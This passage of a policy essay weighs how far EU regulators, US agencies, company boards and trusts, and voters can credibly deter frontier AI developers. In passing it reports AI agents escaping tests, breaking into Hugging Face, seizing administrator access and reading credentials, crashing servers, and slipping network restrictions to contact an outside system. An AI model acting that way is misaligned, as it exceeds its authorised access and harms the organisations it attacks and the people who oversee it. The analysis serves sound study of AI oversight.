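If METR or Apollo published evidence that a developer had broken the AI Act, the European Commission would have the power to act on it. The chance that it would use that power, *x* in the deterrence condition, is much higher for sending a letter than for ordering a recall.

### From a letter to a recall

The Commission normally escalates from requesting information (Article 91) to testing the model (Article 92) to demanding changes or a recall (Article 93). Mondaq describes the requests as binding and puts the maximum fine for ignoring one at 3 percent of turnover, which matches Article 101. Christoph puts the maximum at 1 percent.

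A panel of independent scientists can prompt a test by sending the Commission a formal alert about a systemic risk. Officials would find such an alert awkward to ignore, but they would still decide whether to test.

Before testing a model or demanding changes, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer explains its safeguards and can offer commitments. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules or refusing to cooperate at any of these stages.

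To fine a developer for weak safeguards, the Commission has to show that the safeguards fell short of what the law requires, and the law is vague. Just Security points out that neither the Act nor the guidance on it specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. A developer could contest every finding, as mine operators contested their citations. It is much easier to prove that a company never published a summary of its training data, so the first fines may well be for paperwork violations of that kind.

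According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers generally have longer, until August 2027, to bring models into line with the Act if those models were already on the market when the duties began.

### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates them to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq to 29 August.

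The Commission was slower to make formal demands about the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it by the end of July, according to The Financial Express. IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额* reports that the AI Office found their voluntary explanations insufficient and so sent both companies formal requests in October.

The Commission has also said that the Act can cover models that escape from a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, so the Commission may have to devote much of its first case to defending its authority to bring it.

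By early December the Commission had still gone no further than sending requests. An EU ban on AI systems that generate fake nude images took effect on 2 December. The same day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

Staffing may limit how far the EU can follow up on the letters. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation took six people three months, the unit could complete 24 a year if it did nothing else, or eight if it spent two-thirds of its time on correspondence, meetings and legal work. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose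 models by 2030. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but few people have the skills, and many of them work for the developers.

### When would a fine deter?

Take a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The maximum fine is 3 percent of that, or €600 million. By skipping a safety test, the developer can release a model a few weeks early and gain €300 million, which it keeps even if the Commission finds out. Its loss *S* is then only the fine. It complies if

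300 < *p* × *x* × 600,

so *p* × *x* must be greater than one half. If the Commission detects 60 percent of such violations, it must be willing to impose the maximum fine on more than 83 percent of those it detects. If it detects fewer than half, even certain punishment is not enough.

A smaller fine deters even less. If the fine were half the maximum, or €300 million, the developer would break even only if it were certain to be fined.

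Fast growth also shrinks the maximum fine relative to current turnover, because the Act calculates it from the preceding year's turnover. If the developer's turnover has since tripled to €60 billion, the maximum fine is still €600 million, or 1 percent of current turnover. The gain from an early release has probably grown with the business.

The Commission might take about two years to fine an AI developer, judging by its use of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The duties of very large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. It fined X 120 million euros in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened against an AI developer in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

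Fining X also exposed the Commission to retaliation. Later that month, the US government responded by barring Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The Commission still continued to act against technology companies. In late July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported billions of euros in EU fines on Big Tech within a single week. The Commission is therefore willing to fine powerful companies, at least under laws it has enforced for years.

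### Taking a model off the European market

Suppose our developer earns €5 billion a year in the EU, a quarter of its turnover, and 60 percent of that €5 billion comes from one model. If the Commission removed the model from the EU market for six months, the developer would lose €1.5 billion in sales, less whatever it saved on running costs. *p* × *x* would have to exceed only about 0.2 for the expected loss to outweigh a gain of €300 million.

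But European customers would share the loss. If they would rather pay 20 percent more for the model than switch to another, a six-month withdrawal costs them about €300 million on top of the disruption. The cost is lower if a competitor sells a model nearly as good. It is much higher if all the leading developers have the same weakness, because the Commission would then have to leave customers without a good alternative or punish one company for what its competitors also do.

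A European regulator has used its powers against an AI developer, though under a different law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. It restored access after making some of the changes the regulator wanted, telling users more about how it handled their data and letting them object. But ChatGPT was only four months old then, and far fewer businesses depended on it than depend on leading models now.

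A partial restriction might be easier to impose than a full recall. The Commission could, for example, let a model stay available for office work but require the developer to switch off its ability to act on its own in outside computer systems. Most users would lose little, so the threat would be more credible.

### What can American states do?

The main state laws on frontier developers are California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later.

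| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |
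| Power to halt a model | None | None |

The maximum penalty for a breach of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. California's attorney general alleges 80 losses of control at OpenAI. If a court treated each one as a separate breach and imposed the maximum for all of them, the total would be $80 million, or 0.4 percent of $20 billion.

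The penalties could still encourage companies to file reports, since filing one takes little effort. SB 53 also makes a company's published safety plan enforceable, so a developer that promises a test and skips it breaks the law. But a company can protect itself by promising less.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

One government has already stopped a leading model after its release. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, according to R Street Institute, an American think tank. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

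Commerce relied on export control rules that let it tell a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that the company needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

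The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered foreigners of every nationality but cited a rule on military intelligence users from a short list of countries. Export rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks a model a question never receives its weights or code, and Commerce had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could still argue that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers.

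In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He also mentions that export controls had not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software online, so in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

The two sides disagreed about the need for the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and issued the order only after the company refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public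 models could also find, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the flaw.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick said the government had been working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

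The suspension shows that the US government can stop a model within hours, even on doubtful legal authority. A court might eventually have annulled the order, but a company that loses sales every day has a strong reason to settle first. If our developer earned 40 percent of its €20 billion in annual sales from a suspended model, it would lose nearly €400 million in sales over an 18-day suspension. That is two-thirds of the maximum European fine, and the developer would lose it immediately, while a fine would come years later.

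It is less clear what the suspension deters. If Sacks's account is right, developers have learnt to take an informal request from Washington seriously, since an order may follow. If Anthropic's is right, a model can be suspended over a flaw that its competitors share, and careful testing offers little protection. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Developers have less reason to comply if they expect a sanction either way.

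The method would also fail to stop some releases. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a pre-2025 legal memorandum on federal powers, notes that US export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain. A developer that published its model's weights might therefore escape the control that stopped Fable.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in conflict with the government before June. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security.

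Rozenshtein calls this designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court when the June order arrived. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes "bad blood" between the company and the officials involved. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving that the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out.

In making the designation, the government used its power over military purchasing against a company that had refused to loosen its own restrictions. It was not punishing a breach of any safety rule. If other developers took a lesson from this, it was that safety restrictions can hurt a company when the government dislikes them. The designation doesn't prove that the June order had the same motive, because the reported flaw may have been serious. But it gives other developers a reason to think that their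 own risk depends partly on how well they get on with the administration.

Both episodes weaken a common reason to doubt that Washington would act against an AI developer, namely that it depends on the company. Just Security argued in the spring that the US government depends on a company with which it is openly at odds. That dependence did not prevent the June order, though it may help explain why the government restored its own access first.

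### Other federal powers

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement under consumer protection law that required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. These AI models were much smaller than those of today's leading developers. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

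The memorandum also discusses the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department used it to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, until President Trump revoked the underlying order. On paper, the act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities, so a president could deny scarce chips to a dangerous project. But no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a developer would have little reason to fear it.

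The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but the FTC might be able to enforce it indirectly, because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers. It could have a case against a developer that advertised its audits and then turned the auditors away, although it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

### How likely is a sanction?

The table gives rough estimates of *x* for the European Commission, assuming it has good evidence of a serious breach by a large American developer. These estimates are judgements based on a short record, and a reader could reasonably double or halve the lower two.

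| Step | Estimated *x* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 0.9 | The AI Office sent requests within weeks of gaining its powers |
| Formal proceedings | 0.6 | Bloomberg's sources expected two cases by January; the DSA cases began quickly |
| Fine within three years | 0.3 | Other digital laws have led to large fines, but this one is new and vague |
| Removal from the market | 0.05 | The Commission has never done it; users would suffer and the United States might retaliate |

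Suppose *p* is 0.6 and the typical fine is half the maximum. Our developer's expected fine is then 0.6 × 0.3 × €300 million, or €54 million, and its expected loss from removal is 0.6 × 0.05 × €1.5 billion, or €45 million. The total is about €100 million, only a third of what the developer gains from releasing its model early.

The same threat could deter many violations that would save a company less money. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs well under a million dollars, and extra staff to monitor a risky test might cost a few million. If skipping these precautions would be a breach, a company that faces an expected loss of €100 million has a strong reason to pay for them. The Commission's powers are therefore more likely to improve routine safety work than to delay a flagship release.

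A disaster would change the estimates. If a model had shut down several European hospitals, *p* might be 0.9, the chance of a fine 0.8 and the fine the full €600 million. The expected loss would then be €432 million, enough to deter the early release. But managers decide whether to release the model before they know whether anything will go wrong. If they think the chance of such a disaster is one in a hundred, it adds only a few million euros to their expected loss.

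In the United States, *x* varies too much between companies and administrations for a single estimate to be useful. Competition with China gives Washington a reason to avoid long suspensions, since every month lost would help Chinese developers catch up. Rozenshtein adds that a prolonged ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. A pause of two or three weeks would do the country much less harm, so the threat of one is more credible than the threat of a permanent ban.

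### Supervisors who never leave

A government could avoid relying on rare, drastic sanctions by supervising AI developers continuously, as regulators do with banks. Wills proposes this kind of supervision, and his *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* sets three conditions for it: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision can, and the goal is important enough to justify trusting officials with wide discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets all three.

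Bank supervisors read regular reports, attend meetings and ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision. If an answer worries them, they investigate further. An AI supervisor could start by reviewing how a company manages risk and then repeat a safety test whose result looked surprising.

Continuous supervision would raise *p* and might also raise *x*. A supervisor can ask for another test or a week's delay far more easily than it can order a recall. It would make such requests often, so developers would know whether it was willing to act.

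The number of staff needed is manageable because there are so few frontier developers. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that size for five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people, two to three times the size of the Commission's evaluation unit. The developers could pay for these teams through fees, as banks commonly do.

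The main objection is *regulatory capture*, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Some may hope for a well-paid job at the developer, while others may adopt its outlook after years of working with its staff. Supervisors are especially vulnerable because they have wide discretion and keep most of what they learn confidential. A captured supervisor would still detect violations but would excuse them, so *p* would be high and *x* close to zero.

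Wills suggests precautions such as moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised. Supervisors could also examine the same issue at all the developers at once, which would make special treatment of one company easier to spot. But rotation wastes some of the knowledge that makes a dedicated team useful, and a long wait before joining a developer would discourage applicants whom the government already struggles to pay enough.

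Discretion also allows officials to be too harsh. An administration with a grudge against a developer could order one test after another until the company gave in on something unrelated. Anthropic made a similar point in its statement on Fable, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models but asking for a transparent process based on law and technical fact. Courts could review any order to delay or withdraw a model, and the supervisor could publish how many examinations it carried out at each company and how many changes it required. Outsiders could then tell whether a year with few required changes was due to few problems or to little examination.

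## Can a company's own board or trustees stop it?

A company's directors can ask for any document, question the engineers and sit in the meeting where managers decide whether to release a model. Their chance of detecting a violation, *p*, should therefore be higher than any government's. But they rely on managers for most of their information and on employees to carry out their decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to quit.

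### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 the board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders.

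On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news shortly before the public did.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Late on Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees.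 By late Tuesday Altman had agreed to return, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but using it would have destroyed most of what the board controlled. Suppose the directors thought the dismissal was worth 20 to the mission, and the company with all its staff was worth 100. If they expected more than a fifth of that value to leave with Altman, giving way was the better choice. More than 90% of the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, which had the chips they needed and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The directors might have been left running an almost empty company while its former employees built similar models at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no say.

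Nobody knows how many of the OpenAI employees who signed would have left. But each signature made leaving look safer, and staying look worse, to the next person. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Other observers blame the board's preparation. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but hastily, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without giving Altman a chance to respond, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, gave examples of what had damaged that trust only in 2024, when she said that the board had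 learnt of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had misinformed it about safety processes. If employees had heard this in November, with evidence, fewer might have signed the letter.

Both explanations are probably right, because how many people leave depends on what they can get elsewhere and on what they think of the decision. But even a better-prepared OpenAI board would have had to persuade four-fifths of the staff to stay while Microsoft was offering them jobs and their share sale was in doubt. Altman also lost little, since he was out of his job for less than five days, so a later board would have trouble making him believe a threat to dismiss him.

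Employees have much less reason to walk out over one delayed model than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive. A power to delay releases may therefore be more credible than a power to dismiss the chief executive, even though it is legally weaker.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

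The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who said its concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. The committee existed before the reorganisation, and early in 2025 OpenAI (2025) already described it as able to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The agreement added a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it obliges the company's directors to consider only the mission on such matters, not shareholders' financial interests.

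These conditions are some of the best evidence in the AI industry that an unused right can change behaviour. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after prompting from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. Either could have challenged the reorganisation in court, but neither did. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

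The attorneys general may not have been solely responsible, since OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk and criticism from former employees. But their position met every condition for deterrence. They knew about the plan in advance, they could delay it, and delay was expensive for OpenAI because part of a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on finishing the reorganisation.

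They lost much of this leverage once they agreed. If OpenAI breaks a promise now, California has to prove it in a San Francisco court. Bonta said in September 2025 that safe deployment would be "required and enforced", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). His later lawsuit alleging 80 losses of control suggests he is at least willing to sue.

The foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to a weakening of its power to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but no veto. The foundation's own board may give up the special shares that carry the foundation's rights.

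### What reaches the safety committee?

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice and had often caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and reports him saying that nobody pushed back. Managers therefore have reason to expect the committee to delay a model again. How much a delay would worry them is harder to say, because OpenAI has not published which models it held back or for how long.

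Detection looks like the bigger weakness. Some OpenAI employees saw signs of trouble well before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin to communicate on an improvised message board; a team notices that month but does not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advise that stopping the test is not required |
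| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |

By September OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about these events before the attack. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The members depend on an employee to recognise a warning and a manager to pass it up. If employees recognise half the warnings and managers pass up half of those, only a quarter reach the committee, even if the company keeps good records.

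It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the test. It can halt a release, but the break-in began during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which safety and security decisions need the committee's approval.

The two boards hardly check each other, because every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board as of September. To remove the company's directors, most of the foundation's directors would have had to vote to remove themselves. The agreement required a second foundation-only director by late October, but OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain published its review. In July it had instead appointed two people to both boards, both of whom run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation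 is a "grantmaking organization", although the foundation also has the power to replace the company's whole board.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and later designed a different arrangement. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised on the design as outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees' power was to grow until they elected a majority of the directors. The trustees reached that point in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that they had appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. They now elect four of the seven directors.

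The trustees cannot halt a release. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can only elect and remove directors, who could do either. If one of their four directors sided with the other three, the trustees would lose the vote and would have to replace that person and try again. A threat to replace directors may influence a company's general course, but it is poorly suited to stopping a model due out next week.

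Before Anthropic was listed, AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI developers' safety practices, raised the more basic objection that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, on terms the company had not published. The site complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) calls an investor supermajority's power to end the arrangement a "kill switch".

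Anthropic had explained in 2023 that the Trust was an experiment that might need correcting, so it allowed large supermajorities of stockholders to change the rules without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. This is a sensible reason to have an override, and a supermajority is hard to assemble, so the trustees could probably win a minor dispute. But the Trust is supposed to matter most when the trustees want to do something very expensive, such as shelving the company's best model, and investors would be most united then.

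### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust.

Anthropic's founders and employees together now seem able to overrule its Trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's registration document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If he is right, the trustees have less to fear from outside investors and more from the people they are meant to check. Employees could vote with the founders to overrule the trustees, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to get their way.

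The founders' control can end if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days in a row, which begins a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders' share and the employees' special voting shares then disappear. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that the Trust would keep its right to appoint directors. The trustees may therefore have the most power once the founders have left, which could be long after the decisions that matter most for safety.

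Now that Anthropic is listed, a halt could also visibly lower its share price. The company was worth about $2 trillion after its first day of trading, so if an unexpected halt cut the share price by 10 percent, shareholders, many of them employees, would lose about $200 billion. Delaware law also lets anyone with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit and purpose. Shareholders could use such a suit to challenge a halt or a reckless release, although courts give directors wide latitude.

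Outsiders did gain information, because Anthropic had to publish the share structure that AI Lab Watch had found opaque. Oddly, the Trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on its nominating committee.

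OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not necessarily weaken the foundation, because the company needs the foundation's approval to create new shares that vote on directors. But a commentator in Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement to get a better valuation. The agreement can end only if both parties consent in writing, so such a request would give California back some of the leverage it had in 2025.

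### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI paused several times in the summer and autumn. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Not For Private Gain review attributes this pause to the company, although it says the safety committee was to oversee the investigation of the break-in.

Managers had strong reasons of their own to pause. The agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, so continuing as before would have endangered the company. The new model, GPT-6 Astra, was also approaching a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for pausing further development until safeguards are ready.

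California's safety law probably had little to do with OpenAI's action in August. OpenAI had published a separate, narrower policy in May to comply with that law. According to Not For Private Gain, that policy leaves out the commitment to stop development, so the state could not have fined OpenAI for breaking the promise it acted on.

The next pause began in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and then all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. By then a US senator and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating the company, so fear of an outside sanction may have contributed. But the incident was the latest in a series that OpenAI had failed to prevent, so managers had an obvious reason to stop even without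 outside pressure.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a more plausible example of deterrence by the safety committee. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reports describe this as the company's decision, but the committee can block releases, and managers knew that it had delayed two models before. They may have withdrawn this one because they expected a refusal, but they may equally have worried about customers, lawsuits or another break-in. Internal records could help to settle this, for instance by showing whether managers discussed the committee's likely view before they shelved the model.

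In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its safety policy, Semafor reported that month, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The earlier policy required the board to approve such changes in consultation with the Trust, so the trustees could object but had no veto. They also did not have a majority of the board until April. The trustees did not prevent the change, but they may have agreed with it, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival.

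Yet in August, after its own models had broken into outside organisations, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. The abandoned pledge can't explain that decision. A recent and embarrassing failure is the simpler explanation, as it is for OpenAI's August pause.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz, however, had read the registration document as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Losing ground to competitors would be a bigger obstacle to a pause than money. The Tech Portal puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion and the purchases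 and leases due within a year at $69.8 billion, enough to cover almost two years of such commitments at that rate.

OpenAI needs California's consent to end the 2025 agreement, but Anthropic can abandon Amodei's promise without anyone's consent. Investors who felt misled could sue, but only for money they lost, and they may well gain money if the company skips a costly pause.

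## Could the public hold a credible veto over AI developers?

People with no vote inside an AI company may still be able to vote on the laws it must obey. California voters can pass laws by ballot initiative without the governor's consent, and in late 2025 AI companies faced the prospect of such an initiative in a dispute over children's use of chatbots.

### Rival measures in California

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred under-18s from using chatbots unless companies could ensure the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, then proposed putting similar rules to voters in November 2026. In December OpenAI responded with its own measure, which largely repeated existing law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces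 on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

Under the terms of both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would prevail. OpenAI could therefore defeat the stricter rules without persuading anyone to vote against them. If 58 percent of voters had approved the Common Sense measure and 62 percent the OpenAI one, both would have passed, but only OpenAI's would have taken effect.

In January 2026 the two sponsors merged their measures. The combined measure would have made chatbot companies estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and stop aiming advertising at children. It left out Common Sense's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, objected that the measure would also limit families' ability to sue. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quotes another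 critic, who warned that the legislature could change the measure only by a two-thirds vote once voters had approved it.

The sponsors shelved the measure in February and began negotiating with the legislature instead. In September Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, describes "tense negotiations" between OpenAI and the bill's authors. The law requires crisis support, age verification and parental controls, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. OpenAI publicly supported the law.

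The prospect of a vote changed OpenAI's conduct before any ballot took place. The company wrote its own ballot measure in response to Common Sense's, and within weeks it accepted stricter terms than it had first proposed. The obvious explanation is that it feared defeat, but it may also have wanted to secure rules it found acceptable.

The evidence that the ballot threat produced Adam's Law is weaker. The legislature had already passed a strict bill in 2025, before Common Sense filed its measure, so the main obstacle was the governor. He signed the new law more than two months after the deadline for qualifying a measure for the November ballot. By then OpenAI was under other pressure too. At least seven families had sued it by March, according to EPIC. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin's *OpenAI asks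 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026)). In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had designed features to addict children (Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026)).

Few Californians could have made the same threat. The merged measure needed 546,651 valid signatures, which would cost about $5.5 million at an assumed $10 each, before any advertising. OpenAI alone pledged $10 million to the coalition that took over the campaign when it moved to the legislature.

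Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, proposed two ballot measures that would have created watchdogs for AI companies. He withdrew them in February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation" mainly from OpenAI, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had asked a state watchdog to investigate his connections to the industry, which included a stepsister at Anthropic. Oldham said he had never intended a serious campaign, so the measures probably wouldn't have reached a vote anyway. But other amateurs may now reasonably question whether proposing a measure is worth the trouble.

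### Votes on data centres

Local votes are much cheaper to call, but in March 2026, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed only five local measures on data centres for the year. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved one of the first by 66 percent to 34. The measure requires a public vote before the city can create a large tax district to finance development.

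By 4 November, the day after the elections, voters had favoured tighter limits on data centres in 46 of 47 decided measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). Other trackers give slightly different totals. All 18 Ohio communities with a measure on the ballot voted to restrict data centres. In Piqua, one of the 18, voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

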